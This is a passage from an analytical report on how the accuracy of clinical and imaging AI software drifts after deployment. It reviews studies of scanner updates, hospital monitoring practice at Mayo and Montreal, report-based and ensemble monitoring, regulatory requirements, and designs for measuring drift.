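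Only system D used imaging. It used scan settings, some patient details, and measurements computed from CT and MRI scans to predict whether the patient would have an adverse outcome within 30 days. Systems A and B predicted deterioration and sepsis from health records, and system C supported diagnosis with laboratory results. In the table, "early" means the first six months of use and "later" means everything after that.

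| System | AUC before use | AUC early | AUC later | Calibration slope before use | Slope early | Slope later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C, diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, imaging | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A calibration slope of 1 means predicted risks are spread out as widely as they should be. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high and low risks too low.

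Temporal drift accounts for only 0.04 of the 0.07 total fall in System D's AUC. The AUC was already 0.03 below its validation value in the first six months, which may reflect the difference between prepared validation data and live data. Ötles and colleagues found that this difference caused a larger loss than temporal drift in their infection model. The later period lasts at least a year and its AUC of 0.79 is an average, so the AUC may have been lower by the end.

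Kopanitsa concludes that calibration changes earlier and more consistently than ranking. This is true of systems A and B, whose calibration slopes fell by 0.13 in the first six months while their AUCs fell by only 0.01. In the imaging system, however, the AUC fell by 0.03 early on, while the slope was still 0.95, with a confidence interval that included 1. A hospital that followed the general conclusion and checked only calibration could have missed the larger problem in the one system that resembled imaging software.

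The decline looked gradual in all four systems, unlike the jump on each machine in Aberdeen, but the two patterns can be reconciled. Aberdeen's four machines were updated at different times, so a single line for the whole service would have shown a series of steps, which can look like a gradual change when monthly figures are noisy. Any radiology department that upgrades its scanners one by one could get the same result.

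Kopanitsa also looked for indicators that changed along with calibration. For system D, calibration was most strongly associated with changes in which inputs were available, followed by data delays and missing inputs, some of which came from incomplete extraction of measurements from the scans. Patients' demographics showed almost no association. This suggests that the problem lay in the data pipeline rather than the patients, but the evidence is only correlational. Each system contributes at most about 24 monthly values, and two quantities that both rise or fall steadily for two years will correlate whether or not one causes the other. The regression for system D also models the calibration slope, the measure that changed less.

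Some of the decline may come from doctors acting on the risk estimates and preventing the predicted outcomes, as Kopanitsa acknowledges. The study also excluded systems that hospital staff had retrained or given a new threshold after noticing a problem, so it measures drift only in systems that nobody adjusted. It covers one organisation and anonymises the products. The findings are good evidence that an imaging-based system can lose a meaningful amount of accuracy within two years, but another hospital can't use them to predict how much its own system will lose.

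### An ultrasound update that reordered the models

A software update can also improve performance. Shear wave elastography is an ultrasound technique that estimates how stiff a lump is by measuring how fast a wave travels through the tissue. Cancers tend to be stiffer than benign lumps. The manufacturer of one such system released new software that measures higher speeds, so it can display very stiff lumps better. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025) trained several models to identify breast cancer on 1,288 patients measured with the old software. They then tested the models on 385 patients from another centre whose lumps a doctor had measured with both the old and the new software.

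| Model | AUC, old software | AUC, new software |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression with a penalty | 0.902 | 0.941 |
| Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) | 0.872 | 0.934 |
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |

The patients and the biopsy results are the same in both columns, so the software update caused the differences. It improved two models and damaged the third, although the evidence for the damage is weaker (p = 0.045). A hospital choosing from the external test with the old software would have preferred MARS to XGBoost. After the update, the model it had chosen would have been worse by almost 0.09. (The paper expands MARS as "motivation, ability, role perceptions, and situational factors", a term from management research. The statistical method of that name is multivariate adaptive regression splines.)

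Cai and colleagues attribute the gains partly to the simple structure of logistic regression, but that doesn't explain why the much more complex XGBoost gained most. Alternatively, the new measurements may be more informative about stiff lumps, and MARS may have handled them badly because they lay beyond the range it was trained on. The average speed in the test patients was about 3.0 metres per second with the old software and 4.9 with the new, a rise of more than 60%.

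Such a rise would probably also push more patients above a fixed threshold. These were research models that used a handful of numbers per patient, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how commercial software that reads whole images would respond. Still, the study shows that the effect of a scanner update depends on the model that receives the images, so a hospital can't look it up for the update alone.

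### When COVID-19 changed the X-rays but not the AUC

Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, studied a case where the input changed dramatically but measured performance hardly changed. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* cites this as the earlier work on the mismatch between input change and performance. The study used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. A neural network looked for 14 findings in each image. The reference standard came from software that extracted the same 14 findings from radiologists' reports.

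They watched for input change as follows:

1. A second network reduced each image to 512 numbers.
2. They joined these to the first network's 14 outputs.
3. They took 500 images from one period and 500 from a later one, with a gap of 30 days between the periods.
4. A statistical test, maximum mean discrepancy, estimated how likely the two sets were to differ so much by chance.

The test detected a change when COVID-19 patients began to arrive in spring 2020 and again when the first wave ended, though with a delay. The average AUC across the 14 findings stayed about the same throughout.

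This doesn't mean that the network worked well on the new disease, because COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings it was scored on. If it marked a hazy lung as an opacity and the radiologist's report mentioned an opacity, it was scored as correct. The average also hides changes in individual findings. If the AUC for one finding fell by 0.10 and the other 13 stayed the same, the average would fall by only 0.007. In other experiments, Kore and colleagues artificially changed the patient mix and confirmed that scores for single findings changed more than averages did. The number of flagged patients could also have risen without changing the AUC.

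The artificial experiments also show that a statistical alarm gives a hospital little information about harm. With 4,000 images in each set, the method detected 5% extra patients aged 18 to 35, but needed 30% extra patients over 65 to trigger an alarm. With 500 images, it did not detect even 50% extra male patients. COVID-19 triggered the alarm with 500 images, so it must have changed the images much more than the extra male patients did. A small hospital that takes months to collect 4,000 X-rays would miss many milder changes or detect them late.

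Kore and colleagues argue that hospitals should use such alarms as a reason to check performance again. That seems right, as long as staff don't take an alarm as evidence that performance has dropped, or the lack of one as evidence that it is stable. The opposite happened with the Aberdeen update, when the AI's recall rate tripled but the people reading the images noticed nothing that affected their work.

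### How often does software degrade?

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) combined 32 datasets with four standard types of model and saw degradation over time in 91% of the 128 combinations. Articles about drift often cite only this figure for how commonly models degrade.

The datasets covered flight delays at American airports (15), share prices (11), waiting times for examinations at outpatient clinics (4) and weather in Basel (2). Airports and shares therefore supplied 104 of the 128 combinations. None of the datasets contained medical images, and the models predicted numbers, such as the next day's temperature or a delay in minutes, not diagnoses.

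The researchers trained each model on a year of data, tested it at a random later date, and divided its error on that date by its error at the time of training. They repeated this 20,000 times with different dates. This is a reasonable way to study ageing, but it only simulates deployment. They also chose datasets without abrupt changes, so the results don't cover events like the one that caused the trouble in Aberdeen. The 91% figure includes every combination that degraded, however slightly.

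The 91% figure lost its original context as it spread. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024) gives it as the share of "deployed AI models" whose performance declined. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) point out that it is not an estimate for pathology tools and describe degradation as a risk, not a certainty. Vela and colleagues make the more modest finding that, on the same data, one type of model could stay accurate for years while another broke down after a good first year. The elastography update offers the same lesson for medical data.

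The same tutorial states that a model for outlining organs in cancer radiotherapy declined three years after deployment, but that deployment was also simulated. The study, *Performance Deterioration of Deep Learning Models after Clinical Deployment* (2022), used data from 1,328 men treated for prostate cancer at one Texas centre between 2006 and 2022. The researchers trained a U-Net on the patients up to 2011 and tested it on later ones. No clinic could have been using this model in 2012, because the U-Net design dates from 2015. The study is still relevant evidence, much like the Aberdeen archive, because it replays real patients in their real order. It describes how a model trained on patients up to 2011 would have aged under one centre's scanning and treatment practices.

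### Software that stayed stable

There is some evidence of stability, but it is weaker than it first appears. The largest example comes from a company, DeepHealth, which has the abstract on its website. *Model Drift Analysis in Real-World Use* (Onieva, Louis and colleagues, 2022) analysed results from a commercial product that marks mammograms as suspicious or not suspicious. The data covered 303,222 examinations at 66 clinical settings in the United States from May 2021 to April 2022. At each of the product's three thresholds, the highest and lowest monthly shares marked as suspicious differed by at most 1.5 percentage points.

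This rules out a large change that affected most settings at once, but not an event like Aberdeen's. If the 66 settings were of equal size and the share of suspicious results rose by 20 percentage points at four of them, the overall share would rise by only 1.2 points, which is within the reported range. The company had the data to analyze results by setting or, better, by machine, which would have been far more informative.

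The analysis also contains no cancer outcomes. The share of suspicious results can stay stable while sensitivity falls sharply, as in the earlier example of a worn detector. Onieva and colleagues conclude that they saw no significant model drift, but they observed a stable output, which is reassuring about workload and provides little evidence about accuracy. The records in *Monitoring Methodology for an AI Tool for Breast Cancer Screening* have a similar limit. They contain scores from three versions of another product, used at four American centres between April 2021 and December 2022, so any change in the scores could come from an update to the AI.

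*Artificial intelligence and consistency in patient care* compared an AI model's ratings of breast density with those of 39 radiologists. The study covered 61,177 women at 50 American sites, each with at least three mammograms between 2016 and 2021. Density changes slowly, so a rating that goes up and then down is usually an error. The AI's rating stayed constant for 81.0% of the women, compared with 56.8% for the radiologists. It went both up and down for 4.9% of the women, compared with 15.3% for the radiologists.

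If scanner updates in those years had strongly shifted the AI's ratings, many more women should have changed category. This is decent evidence that software can stay consistent through ordinary changes at many sites. However, all the machines came from one manufacturer, Hologic, so the study did not test a change of make. Consistency also does not show accuracy, since a model that put every woman in the same category would be 100% consistent. And because density is a feature of the whole breast, a model that measures it may be less affected by a sharper image than one that looks for a small tumour.

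These results, along with the model that graded old and recent Swedish prostate biopsies about equally well, make it implausible that most imaging software gets worse quickly everywhere. They can't show how often it fails, partly because nobody knows which results go unpublished.

Because problems are often discovered by chance, the literature probably overrepresents failures. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, hospitals often rely on informal feedback from users, retrospective audits and reports of adverse events. These methods detect problems, and a department that finds none has little reason to write a paper. Cook and colleagues note that few reports of practical monitoring experience exist. For example, if a product went wrong at 10 of 100 hospitals, and half of the failures but only one in 30 of the uneventful cases led to a paper, journals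 would publish five accounts of failure and three of stability, and a reader would think that the product usually fails.

Vendors have the opposite incentive. A company that analyses its own logs is more likely to publish a stable result than a jump, and a hospital that finds a jump may just get a new threshold from the vendor and publish nothing. It is unclear which of these opposing biases is stronger, so the number of published cases doesn't show how often such failures happen. Many failures also go unnoticed and so are never published. The Aberdeen researchers found theirs because they had broken the recall rate down by month and by machine. With one figure for the whole service, they might well have reported that the product worked after a local adjustment.

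## What hospitals, regulators and accreditors monitor after installation

The Aberdeen researchers found the tripled recall rate in archived images, long after the scanner updates that caused it. A hospital that keeps good records while its software runs could notice a similar problem within weeks. These records cover every examination, which research studies seldom do, but they rarely include the correct diagnosis. How useful they are as evidence depends on what staff count and what they use in place of the correct diagnosis.

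### What the Mayo Clinic counts

Software can fail without giving a wrong answer if the images never reach it. Cook and colleagues describe two such cases among the Mayo Clinic's 17 in-house algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Most of them outline organs, measure volumes or improve images. When a scanner produces a series of images, a routing program reads its labels, such as the series name, and selects which algorithms to run.

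| How often | What staff check | Main tools |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | Crashes, high memory use, errors that users notice | Automatic emails, error tickets |
| Weekly | Number of runs, failures, changes in scan settings and patients | Dashboards, statistical tests, control charts |
| Yearly | Causes of repeated failures, whether each algorithm still meets a clinical need | A formal review with comments from users |

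The weekly count for an algorithm that traces nerve fibres in brain MRI fell to zero because MRI technologists had changed the description of the series and the routing program no longer recognised it. Support staff ran the algorithm by hand on request until the team rewrote the routing rules. The count for a second algorithm, which outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning, also fell to zero. A change in the hospital's technical architecture had stopped its images from reaching the software, although their descriptions were still correct. Mayo retired this algorithm because another model could already do the job.

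Tests on an external dataset could not have revealed either failure, because they skip the routing step. The total number of runs would not have revealed them either. The nerve-fibre algorithm averages 29 runs a week and the prostate algorithm 32, while one that measures body composition averages 8,158, so losing either of the small ones lowers the total by only about 0.3%. Separate counts for each algorithm can still miss a partial loss. If a fifth of the nerve-fibre scans had gone missing, the weekly count would have dropped by about six, roughly as much as it would vary by chance.

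Mayo also sends an alert when an algorithm receives images from a new scanner model or when a scan setting falls outside the range seen before. This is a sensible way to catch changes in the input, but it might have missed the event in Aberdeen, where the mammography machines stayed the same model. An alert would have been sent there only if the department had tracked the version of the machines' own software.

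A third problem at Mayo did involve a newer type of scanner. An algorithm that outlines the arteries of the neck and brain began to crash on images from photon-counting CT. The monthly share of failed runs rose through much of 2024, but the running average stayed below 5%. After a failure, specialists needed a median of 44 minutes to draw the outlines from scratch, compared with 19 minutes to correct the algorithm's version. The individual error tickets had shown no pattern, but at the annual review, staff compared failed and successful runs and traced the crashes to very large images and very thin slices.

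Mayo then stopped sending images larger than 512 × 512 pixels or slices thinner than 0.5 mm to the algorithm, and began work on a new model. Excluding these scans saved time, because the algorithm had often run for more than an hour on the oversized images before failing. The excluded scans no longer count as attempts, however, so the failure rate can fall even though the algorithm still can't process them.

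Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, describe a system that records a reason for each missing result. At the Montreal Heart Institute, three models that read X-ray videos of the heart's arteries generated 607 jobs in about six weeks, and 92 of them failed. All 92 failed because the examination contained no images of the type the models read. Many of these failures may have been correct refusals. Recording the reason lets staff tell a run of unsuitable examinations from a fault in the model.

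Usage figures need similar care. At Mayo, the number of times radiologists accepted or rejected the body-composition results once rose sharply because one new user had clicked on those results by mistake while looking for another algorithm's.

The Mayo record is good evidence that software can stop delivering results for reasons unrelated to accuracy, but much weaker evidence about temporal drift in accuracy. Radiologists formally accept, reject or send back the output of only four algorithms, and Mayo keeps corrected outlines for only three. Cook and colleagues do not report any algorithm's accuracy year by year. Counts of inputs may still give an indirect warning, since Kopanitsa found that missing and delayed inputs were associated with worse calibration in an imaging-based system.

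### Radiologists' reports as the true answer

The radiologist's report is usually the first reference available for checking the AI's output on a case. Some researchers, including the Emory team, use language models to read these reports in bulk.

*Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT* (Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues, 2025) covered 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices between December 2023 and May 2024. A commercial product from Aidoc had flagged 13,569 of the scans (4.1%) as showing bleeding inside the skull. ChatGPT-4 Turbo extracted the findings from the radiologists' reports, and radiologists checked 200 cases. Every case that ChatGPT labelled as a bleed was one, and 98.8% of those it labelled as free of bleeding had none, which means it missed one or two bleeds in the sample.

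This is a very good result, but the 200 cases can't have been typical of the whole collection. For one or two errors to produce a figure of 98.8%, ChatGPT must have labelled more than a tenth of the sample as bleeds, several times the 4.1% that the product flagged overall, so the sample probably contained extra flagged scans. It also included at most about 165 patients without a bleed. ChatGPT didn't wrongly label any of them, but its false-positive rate could still be nearly 2%. At that rate, it would wrongly report a bleed for about 6,000 patients in the full collection, almost half the number of scans that the product flagged.

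For a hospital that plans to change its equipment, the most useful finding is that the odds that a flag was false were about seven times higher on Philips scanners than on the comparison scanners, after adjustment for other factors. If one flag in ten were false on the comparison scanners, for example, more than four in ten would be false on a Philips scanner. A hospital with only one make of scanner could not have seen this difference. The figures compare scanners at different practices over one six-month period, so they suggest what might happen after a purchase but do not measure a change over time.

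Tracking accuracy over time also requires labels of constant quality. Suppose a hospital scans 10,000 heads a year, of which 400 show a bleed, and its detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%. The language model that labels the scans from their reports finds 98% of the bleeds and wrongly labels 0.5% of the other scans as bleeds. That makes 440 labelled bleeds, of which the detector flagged 354, so measured sensitivity is about 80%. The next year, a new version of the language model cuts the false labels to 0.1%. Measured sensitivity rises to 88%, although the detector, the scanners and the patients are the same. The hospital can check whether the new version caused the change by running both versions on the same old reports.

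The American College of Radiology's registry, Assess-AI, makes this kind of monitoring available to hospitals that can't build it themselves. The college says the registry covers 12 tasks, including detecting brain bleeds, blood clots in the lungs and spinal fractures, and lets a site compare its results with those of other sites that use AI for the same purpose. The list includes breast density but not breast cancer, probably because a mammogram report can't show whether a woman had a cancer that everyone missed. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were joining.

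### Agreement among several models

A hospital can also compare the software's results with those of other software, which gives an immediate signal without needing a report. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) describe the ensembled monitoring model, which they built at Stanford. They trained five neural networks of different designs on a public collection of 18,370 head CTs. Each network decides independently whether a scan shows a bleed, and the system counts how many of the five agree with the commercial product. It needs only the product's final output, which is usually all that manufacturers reveal.

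The researchers tested it on 2,919 CTs from their own institution, of which 1,315 showed a bleed. The results for a commercial product cleared by the FDA were:

| | Product reported a bleed | Product reported no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Product right, all five networks agreed | 632 | 847 |
| Product right, at least one disagreed | 151 | 697 |
| Product wrong, at least one disagreed | 39 | 415 |
| Product wrong, all five networks agreed | 21 | 117 |

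The product was wrong in 9% of cases when all five networks agreed with it and in 35% when at least one disagreed.

The 138 cases in the bottom row are the main weakness. Fang and colleagues describe them as about 4% of all scans, but the more relevant figure is 23% of the product's 592 errors. The product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds in the right-hand column, and all five networks also missed 117 of those, mostly very faint ones. The left-hand column includes scans with features that only looked like bleeding, such as calcium deposits or tumours. Different models tend to fail on the same hard images, and a radiologist who sees six programs agree may look less carefully.

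Whether the warnings are worthwhile depends on how common bleeding is. The system warned radiologists when at most two networks agreed with a reported bleed, or when none agreed that a scan was clear. Fang and colleagues assumed that radiologists would always reach the right answer after a warning, and compared the improvement in accuracy with the rate of unnecessary reviews.

| Prevalence | Reported bleeds: gain in accuracy | Unnecessary reviews | Reported clear: gain in accuracy | Unnecessary reviews |
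|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Fang and colleagues found that the gain outweighed the burden at every prevalence for reported bleeds, but was worthwhile only at 30% prevalence for scans reported as clear. A warning rule that helps on the wards, where about 35% of Stanford's scans showed a bleed, could therefore waste time in the emergency department, where about 7% did.

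Fang and colleagues also propose tracking agreement over weeks or months as a sign of drift, but they did not test this. Their counts suggest that a hospital tracking only agreement could miss a drop in accuracy when bleeds become more common. All five networks agreed with the product on 57% of the scans with a bleed and 54% of those without, so the overall share with full agreement barely depends on prevalence. The product's accuracy does depend on it, because the product was right on 96% of scans without a bleed and only 60% of those with one. If these rates held everywhere, moving from the emergency department's patients to those on the wards would lower accuracy from 94% to 83%, while full agreement would go from 54% to 55%.

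Agreement could be more sensitive to a new scanner, but it would be hard to interpret. If the product and the five networks make the same errors on new images, agreement stays high while accuracy falls. Agreement can also fall because only the five networks do worse on the new images, even though the product is still accurate. Fang and colleagues suggest updating the networks periodically to keep up with new scanners and patients. That is reasonable for warnings about single cases, but each update changes the standard the hospital uses to measure drift. A hospital could run the old and new networks side by side for a while to separate the effect of the update from drift.

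### When the software influences its own marks

All of these methods can give misleading results if the software's output affects which cases people check. Suppose 500 of 10,000 patients have a bleed and a department checks only the flagged scans. At first, the detector finds 450 bleeds and raises 285 false alarms, so 61% of its flags are correct. If its sensitivity then drops from 90% to 80%, it finds 400 bleeds and raises the same 285 false alarms, so 58% of its flags are correct. The department sees a drop of three percentage points, which it could easily dismiss, while missed bleeds have doubled from 50 to 100.

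Checking only cases where the software and the report disagree is better, because it can reveal bleeds that the radiologist saw and the software missed. But it leaves out every case that both got wrong. Hospitals can use Assess-AI to investigate disagreements, but those that check nothing else will miss the shared errors too. Fang and colleagues' results suggest that programs often make the same errors, and a radiologist may well miss some of the same faint bleeds.

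Voluntary feedback is also selective. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians rated 14.9% of the reports that the AI returned over 13 weeks, and 78.1% of those ratings were positive. Kadoury and colleagues warn that this rate is a biased estimate of accuracy, because clinicians look at flagged and discordant cases more often than others. Positive ratings covered about 12% of all reports and negative ratings about 3%, so if clinicians had rated every report, they could have approved anywhere between 12% and 97% of them.

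Approval also improved from week to week, but this could be because different people began to submit ratings. A negative rating doesn't always concern accuracy. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding and 33 for a disagreement over a measurement, while others were for unclear text or slow results.

If the radiologist writes the report after seeing the software's output, the report is no longer an independent check on the software. The table gives invented figures for 500 patients with a bleed at a hospital that treats these reports as the truth.

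| How radiologists work | True sensitivity of the software | Bleeds in the reports | Of these, flagged by the software | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They don't see the output and report 95% of all bleeds | 80% | 475 | 380 | 80% |
| They see it and report 99% of flagged bleeds and 80% of the rest | 80% | 476 | 396 | 83% |
| They rely on it more and report 99% of flagged bleeds and 60% of the rest | 80% | 456 | 396 | 87% |
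| They rely on it as much, but the software has got worse | 70% | 437 | 347 | 79% |

Between the second and third rows, the software seems to improve because radiologists have become less careful with unflagged scans, and the number of bleeds missing from the reports rises from 24 to 44. In the last row, the software's true sensitivity has fallen by ten percentage points, but its measured sensitivity is almost the same as in the first row, so a hospital that compared its silent trial with its third year of use would conclude that nothing had changed.

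The radiologists in the study by Rohren and colleagues worked with Aidoc's assistance, so the reports that ChatGPT read could have this problem. Researchers rechecked the 200 cases and could correct it there, but not in the rest of the 332,809. The bias is smallest when radiologists finish a first reading before the software shows its result, or when the software runs silently. It should also be small for obvious bleeds, which radiologists will report whatever the software shows. With faint bleeds, the software is most likely to fail and its output is most likely to sway the radiologist.

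### What the rules require

As of December 2026, most legal duties to monitor medical AI after sale fall on manufacturers. Expectations for hospitals come mainly from professional bodies. Some rules call for repeated measurement of performance, while others call only for a process, such as a plan or a way to report incidents.

| Rule or programme | Who acts | Status in December 2026 | Repeated performance measurement? |
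|---|---|---|---|
| FDA planned-change rules | Manufacturer | In force, optional | Only when the manufacturer changes the product |
| FDA incident reports | Manufacturer, hospital | In force | No, only a reporting process |
| FDA contract with ECRI | ECRI, volunteer hospitals | Announced in November 2026 | The aim of the work, not yet a duty |
| American College of Radiology practice parameter | Radiology practice | Approved, voluntary | Yes, with no fixed method |
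| American College of Radiology accreditation | Radiology facility | Pilot starts in early 2027 | Assessors look at whether the facility monitors performance |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | In force | Regular reviews of data, not a new accuracy test at each hospital |
| EU AI Act | Manufacturer, hospital | Not yet applicable to medical devices | Manufacturers must collect performance data |
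| UK post-market regulations | Manufacturer | In force since June 2025 | Regular reviews of data, as in the EU |

Under a law Congress passed in December 2022, a manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan for later updates to it. In guidance finalised in December 2024, the FDA recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

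Such a plan leads to repeated performance measurement, because the manufacturer must test each new version against criteria set in advance. But these tests follow software changes, so temporal drift alone does not trigger one. A manufacturer in the same position as the one in Aberdeen could perhaps use such a plan to get advance permission to set a new threshold after each scanner update. This would speed up the repair, but someone would still have to notice the problem first.

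Incident reporting covers unchanged software too. US manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions linked to their devices, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries. These reports can reveal a dangerous fault but not how often it occurs, because they leave out the examinations that went well. They also depend on someone connecting the harm to the software. If an AI product fails to flag a bleed and the radiologist also misses it, the patient's doctors may never suspect the product.

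The FDA has begun to look for ways to measure performance in use. It asked for public comment, then gave a contract to ECRI, a US nonprofit that works on medical safety. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, announced the contract on 18 November and was looking for hospitals to help build a framework for measuring how devices perform over time. He gave no timetable, budget or names of hospitals. The FDA is paying to develop a method, and hospitals have no new obligation yet. ECRI's network for reporting device problems now also covers AI. Schabacker also questioned how much protection human review provides, since a clinician's brief glance at an X-ray doesn't tell a hospital how often its reviewers catch serious errors.

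The American College of Radiology's practice parameter has the most direct recommendation for repeated measurement. It calls for continuous monitoring, with periodic reports on accuracy, calibration, drift, performance in patient subgroups, and whether images follow the routing rules. This list would cover both the Mayo failures and a fall in accuracy. It also recommends that practices log when radiologists accept, reject or override the software, compare their results with a registry, and decide in advance who has the authority to switch a product off. The document is guidance, not a legal standard of care, and it does not specify how often to report, how many cases to check or how large a loss is acceptable. A hospital could follow it by reporting monthly figures for every scanner or one pooled figure a year, but only the monthly scanner figures would be likely to reveal a problem like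 Aberdeen's.

The college announced an accreditation programme based on this document on 1 December 2026. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it will start with 10 pilot sites in early 2027. Assessors will look at governance, security, technical integration, local acceptance testing, staff training and continuous performance monitoring. The programme gives hospitals a reason to follow the guidance, but no facility has been through it yet, so it isn't yet clear how much measurement assessors will expect in practice. Earlier in the year, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) argued in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* that accreditation should include real-time monitoring, and that policymakers should consider requiring manufacturers to make monitoring possible as a condition of use. The second proposal matters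 for hospitals that buy products whose scores they can't export, because they need those scores to plot the distribution.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's quality, performance and safety for as long as it is in use. They must have a surveillance plan with indicators and threshold values for reassessing the balance of benefit and risk. For devices in the middle and upper risk classes, which include most diagnostic imaging software, they must also write a periodic safety update report every one or two years, depending on the class. But the data can come from complaints, the scientific literature and user feedback, and the regulation does not require a new estimate of sensitivity from each hospital. A manufacturer that pools data from all its customers could also miss a jump at a few of them, as a pooled rate from 66 American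 sites would have.

The EU AI Act will require manufacturers of high-risk AI systems to collect performance data throughout a system's lifetime, and organisations that use these systems to monitor their operation according to the manufacturer's instructions. What a European hospital measured would therefore depend largely on those instructions. These duties were originally due to apply to medical devices in August 2027, so no hospital has to comply with them yet.

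Great Britain's new post-market surveillance regulations, which resemble the EU's, took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers must run a surveillance system, report serious incidents, and write periodic reviews for higher-risk classes of device. They must also investigate trends in the data they receive, but the regulations don't require a hospital that updates its mammography machines to measure the AI's recall rate again. Northern Ireland follows the EU rules.

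## Evaluation designs that measure drift directly

A hospital does not need to wait for a rule to measure whether its software still works as well as it did. Its archive already contains dated images from before and after most of the changes that matter, but few hospitals use them this way yet. Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, searched for methods of monitoring clinical AI and found 39 publications. Only nine described a method that someone had tested or used in a clinic, and few gave reasons for their choice of metrics. Most of the designs below come from ordinary epidemiology and quality control, and they work best in combination.

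### A grid of sites and dates

To separate the effect of place from the effect of time, researchers need to test the same model at several sites on several dates. They fix the AI version and the operating threshold, collect dated cases at each site, and fill in a grid. These AUCs are invented:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Hospital B | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
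| Hospital C | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Differences along a row are temporal drift, and differences down a column are differences between sites. In 2023 the model did 0.06 worse at hospital B than at hospital A, but over the next two years it lost only 0.01 at B and 0.04 at A. Someone who compared hospital A in 2023 with hospital B in 2025 would find a loss of 0.07 and could not tell how much of it came from drift and how much from the difference between sites.

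The dates must be those on which the hospital took the images. The model can be newer than the images. The Aberdeen researchers, for example, ran a single version of Mia on three years of archived mammograms. This works only if the archive still holds the images as the scanner produced them.

Mammography departments rarely store unprocessed image data for long, which is largely why AI companies design their products for processed images, according to Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output*. A hospital therefore usually can't check how a new version of the processing software would render an old exposure. If it kept the unprocessed data from a few hundred women around the time of a planned update, and the manufacturer could supply both versions of the software, it could process the same exposures both ways.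 This would give a paired comparison, like the one with rescanned pathology slides, without extra radiation.

### Testing later periods in order

Testing at only two dates can show that performance changed but not how. An AUC that falls from 0.90 to 0.86 over two years may have declined slowly or dropped on the day a scanner was replaced. Testing on images from successive months or quarters distinguishes the two. The first period should start when the software begins to receive live images at the hospital.

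Lee, In and colleagues (2026) describe a weaker and more common version of this design in *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications*, a review of models that predict lung problems around the time of surgery. Of the ten studies that predicted a combination of complications, two tested the model on later patients from the same hospitals, and both found that it did substantially worse. With only one development score and one later score, a reader can't tell whether the patients had changed or the development score was too high.

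Each period also needs the same length of follow-up. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* tested two versions of a commercial product, Transpara, on 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, but to 83.0% when the count also included cancers that appeared in the two years after a screen. If a service compared last year, whose later cancers had not yet been found, with an earlier year that had two full years of follow-up, its software's sensitivity would seem to have risen by about ten percentage points, even if the software, the images and the women screened had not changed.

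### Splitting results by scanner and software version

A single figure for each period can still hide a change, as the three-year average in Aberdeen did. Calculating results separately for each machine and software version avoids this, but can involve many groups. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 mammography machines across the UK between January 2023 and February 2024. There were seven models of machine, each running between two and seven versions of its workstation software. One medical physics department had records of 26 Hologic machines from 2011 to 2024, with two to six software versions in use at any one time.

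Machines running the same software version can produce different images. Two Siemens machines of the same model, both running version VB41A, used different image-processing settings, and their pictures of a test object differed visibly in contrast. One of the settings was named after the screening unit that used it. The seven Fujifilm machines in the audit belonged to five units, and each unit had its own settings. Siemens machines ran at 80% to 150% of the standard radiation dose. A hospital should therefore record the processing settings and dose level with every AI score, along with the machine and software version. The image files contain this information, but each manufacturer stores the processing settings in a different place.

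Splitting the data into groups raises the chance of a false alarm. A service that tests six machines separately at the 5% level has about a one in four chance of at least one. It is better to decide in advance which groups to compare, and to treat an isolated significant result on one machine as a reason to look more closely at that machine.

### Concurrent controls

Suppose a service upgrades some of its machines, and the software's recall rate on those machines rises. Part of the rise may have another cause, such as more women with a family history of cancer attending that month. The machines not yet upgraded are a concurrent control, because a change in the women attending would affect them too. Epidemiologists use the term difference-in-differences for subtracting the change in recall rate on the control machines from the change on the upgraded ones.

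| | Recall rate before | Recall rate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded units | 10% | 28% | +18 points |
| Other units | 10% | 11% | +1 point |

The estimated effect of the upgrade is 18 − 1 = 17 percentage points. If each of the four recall rates comes from 2,000 women, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14 to 20 points.

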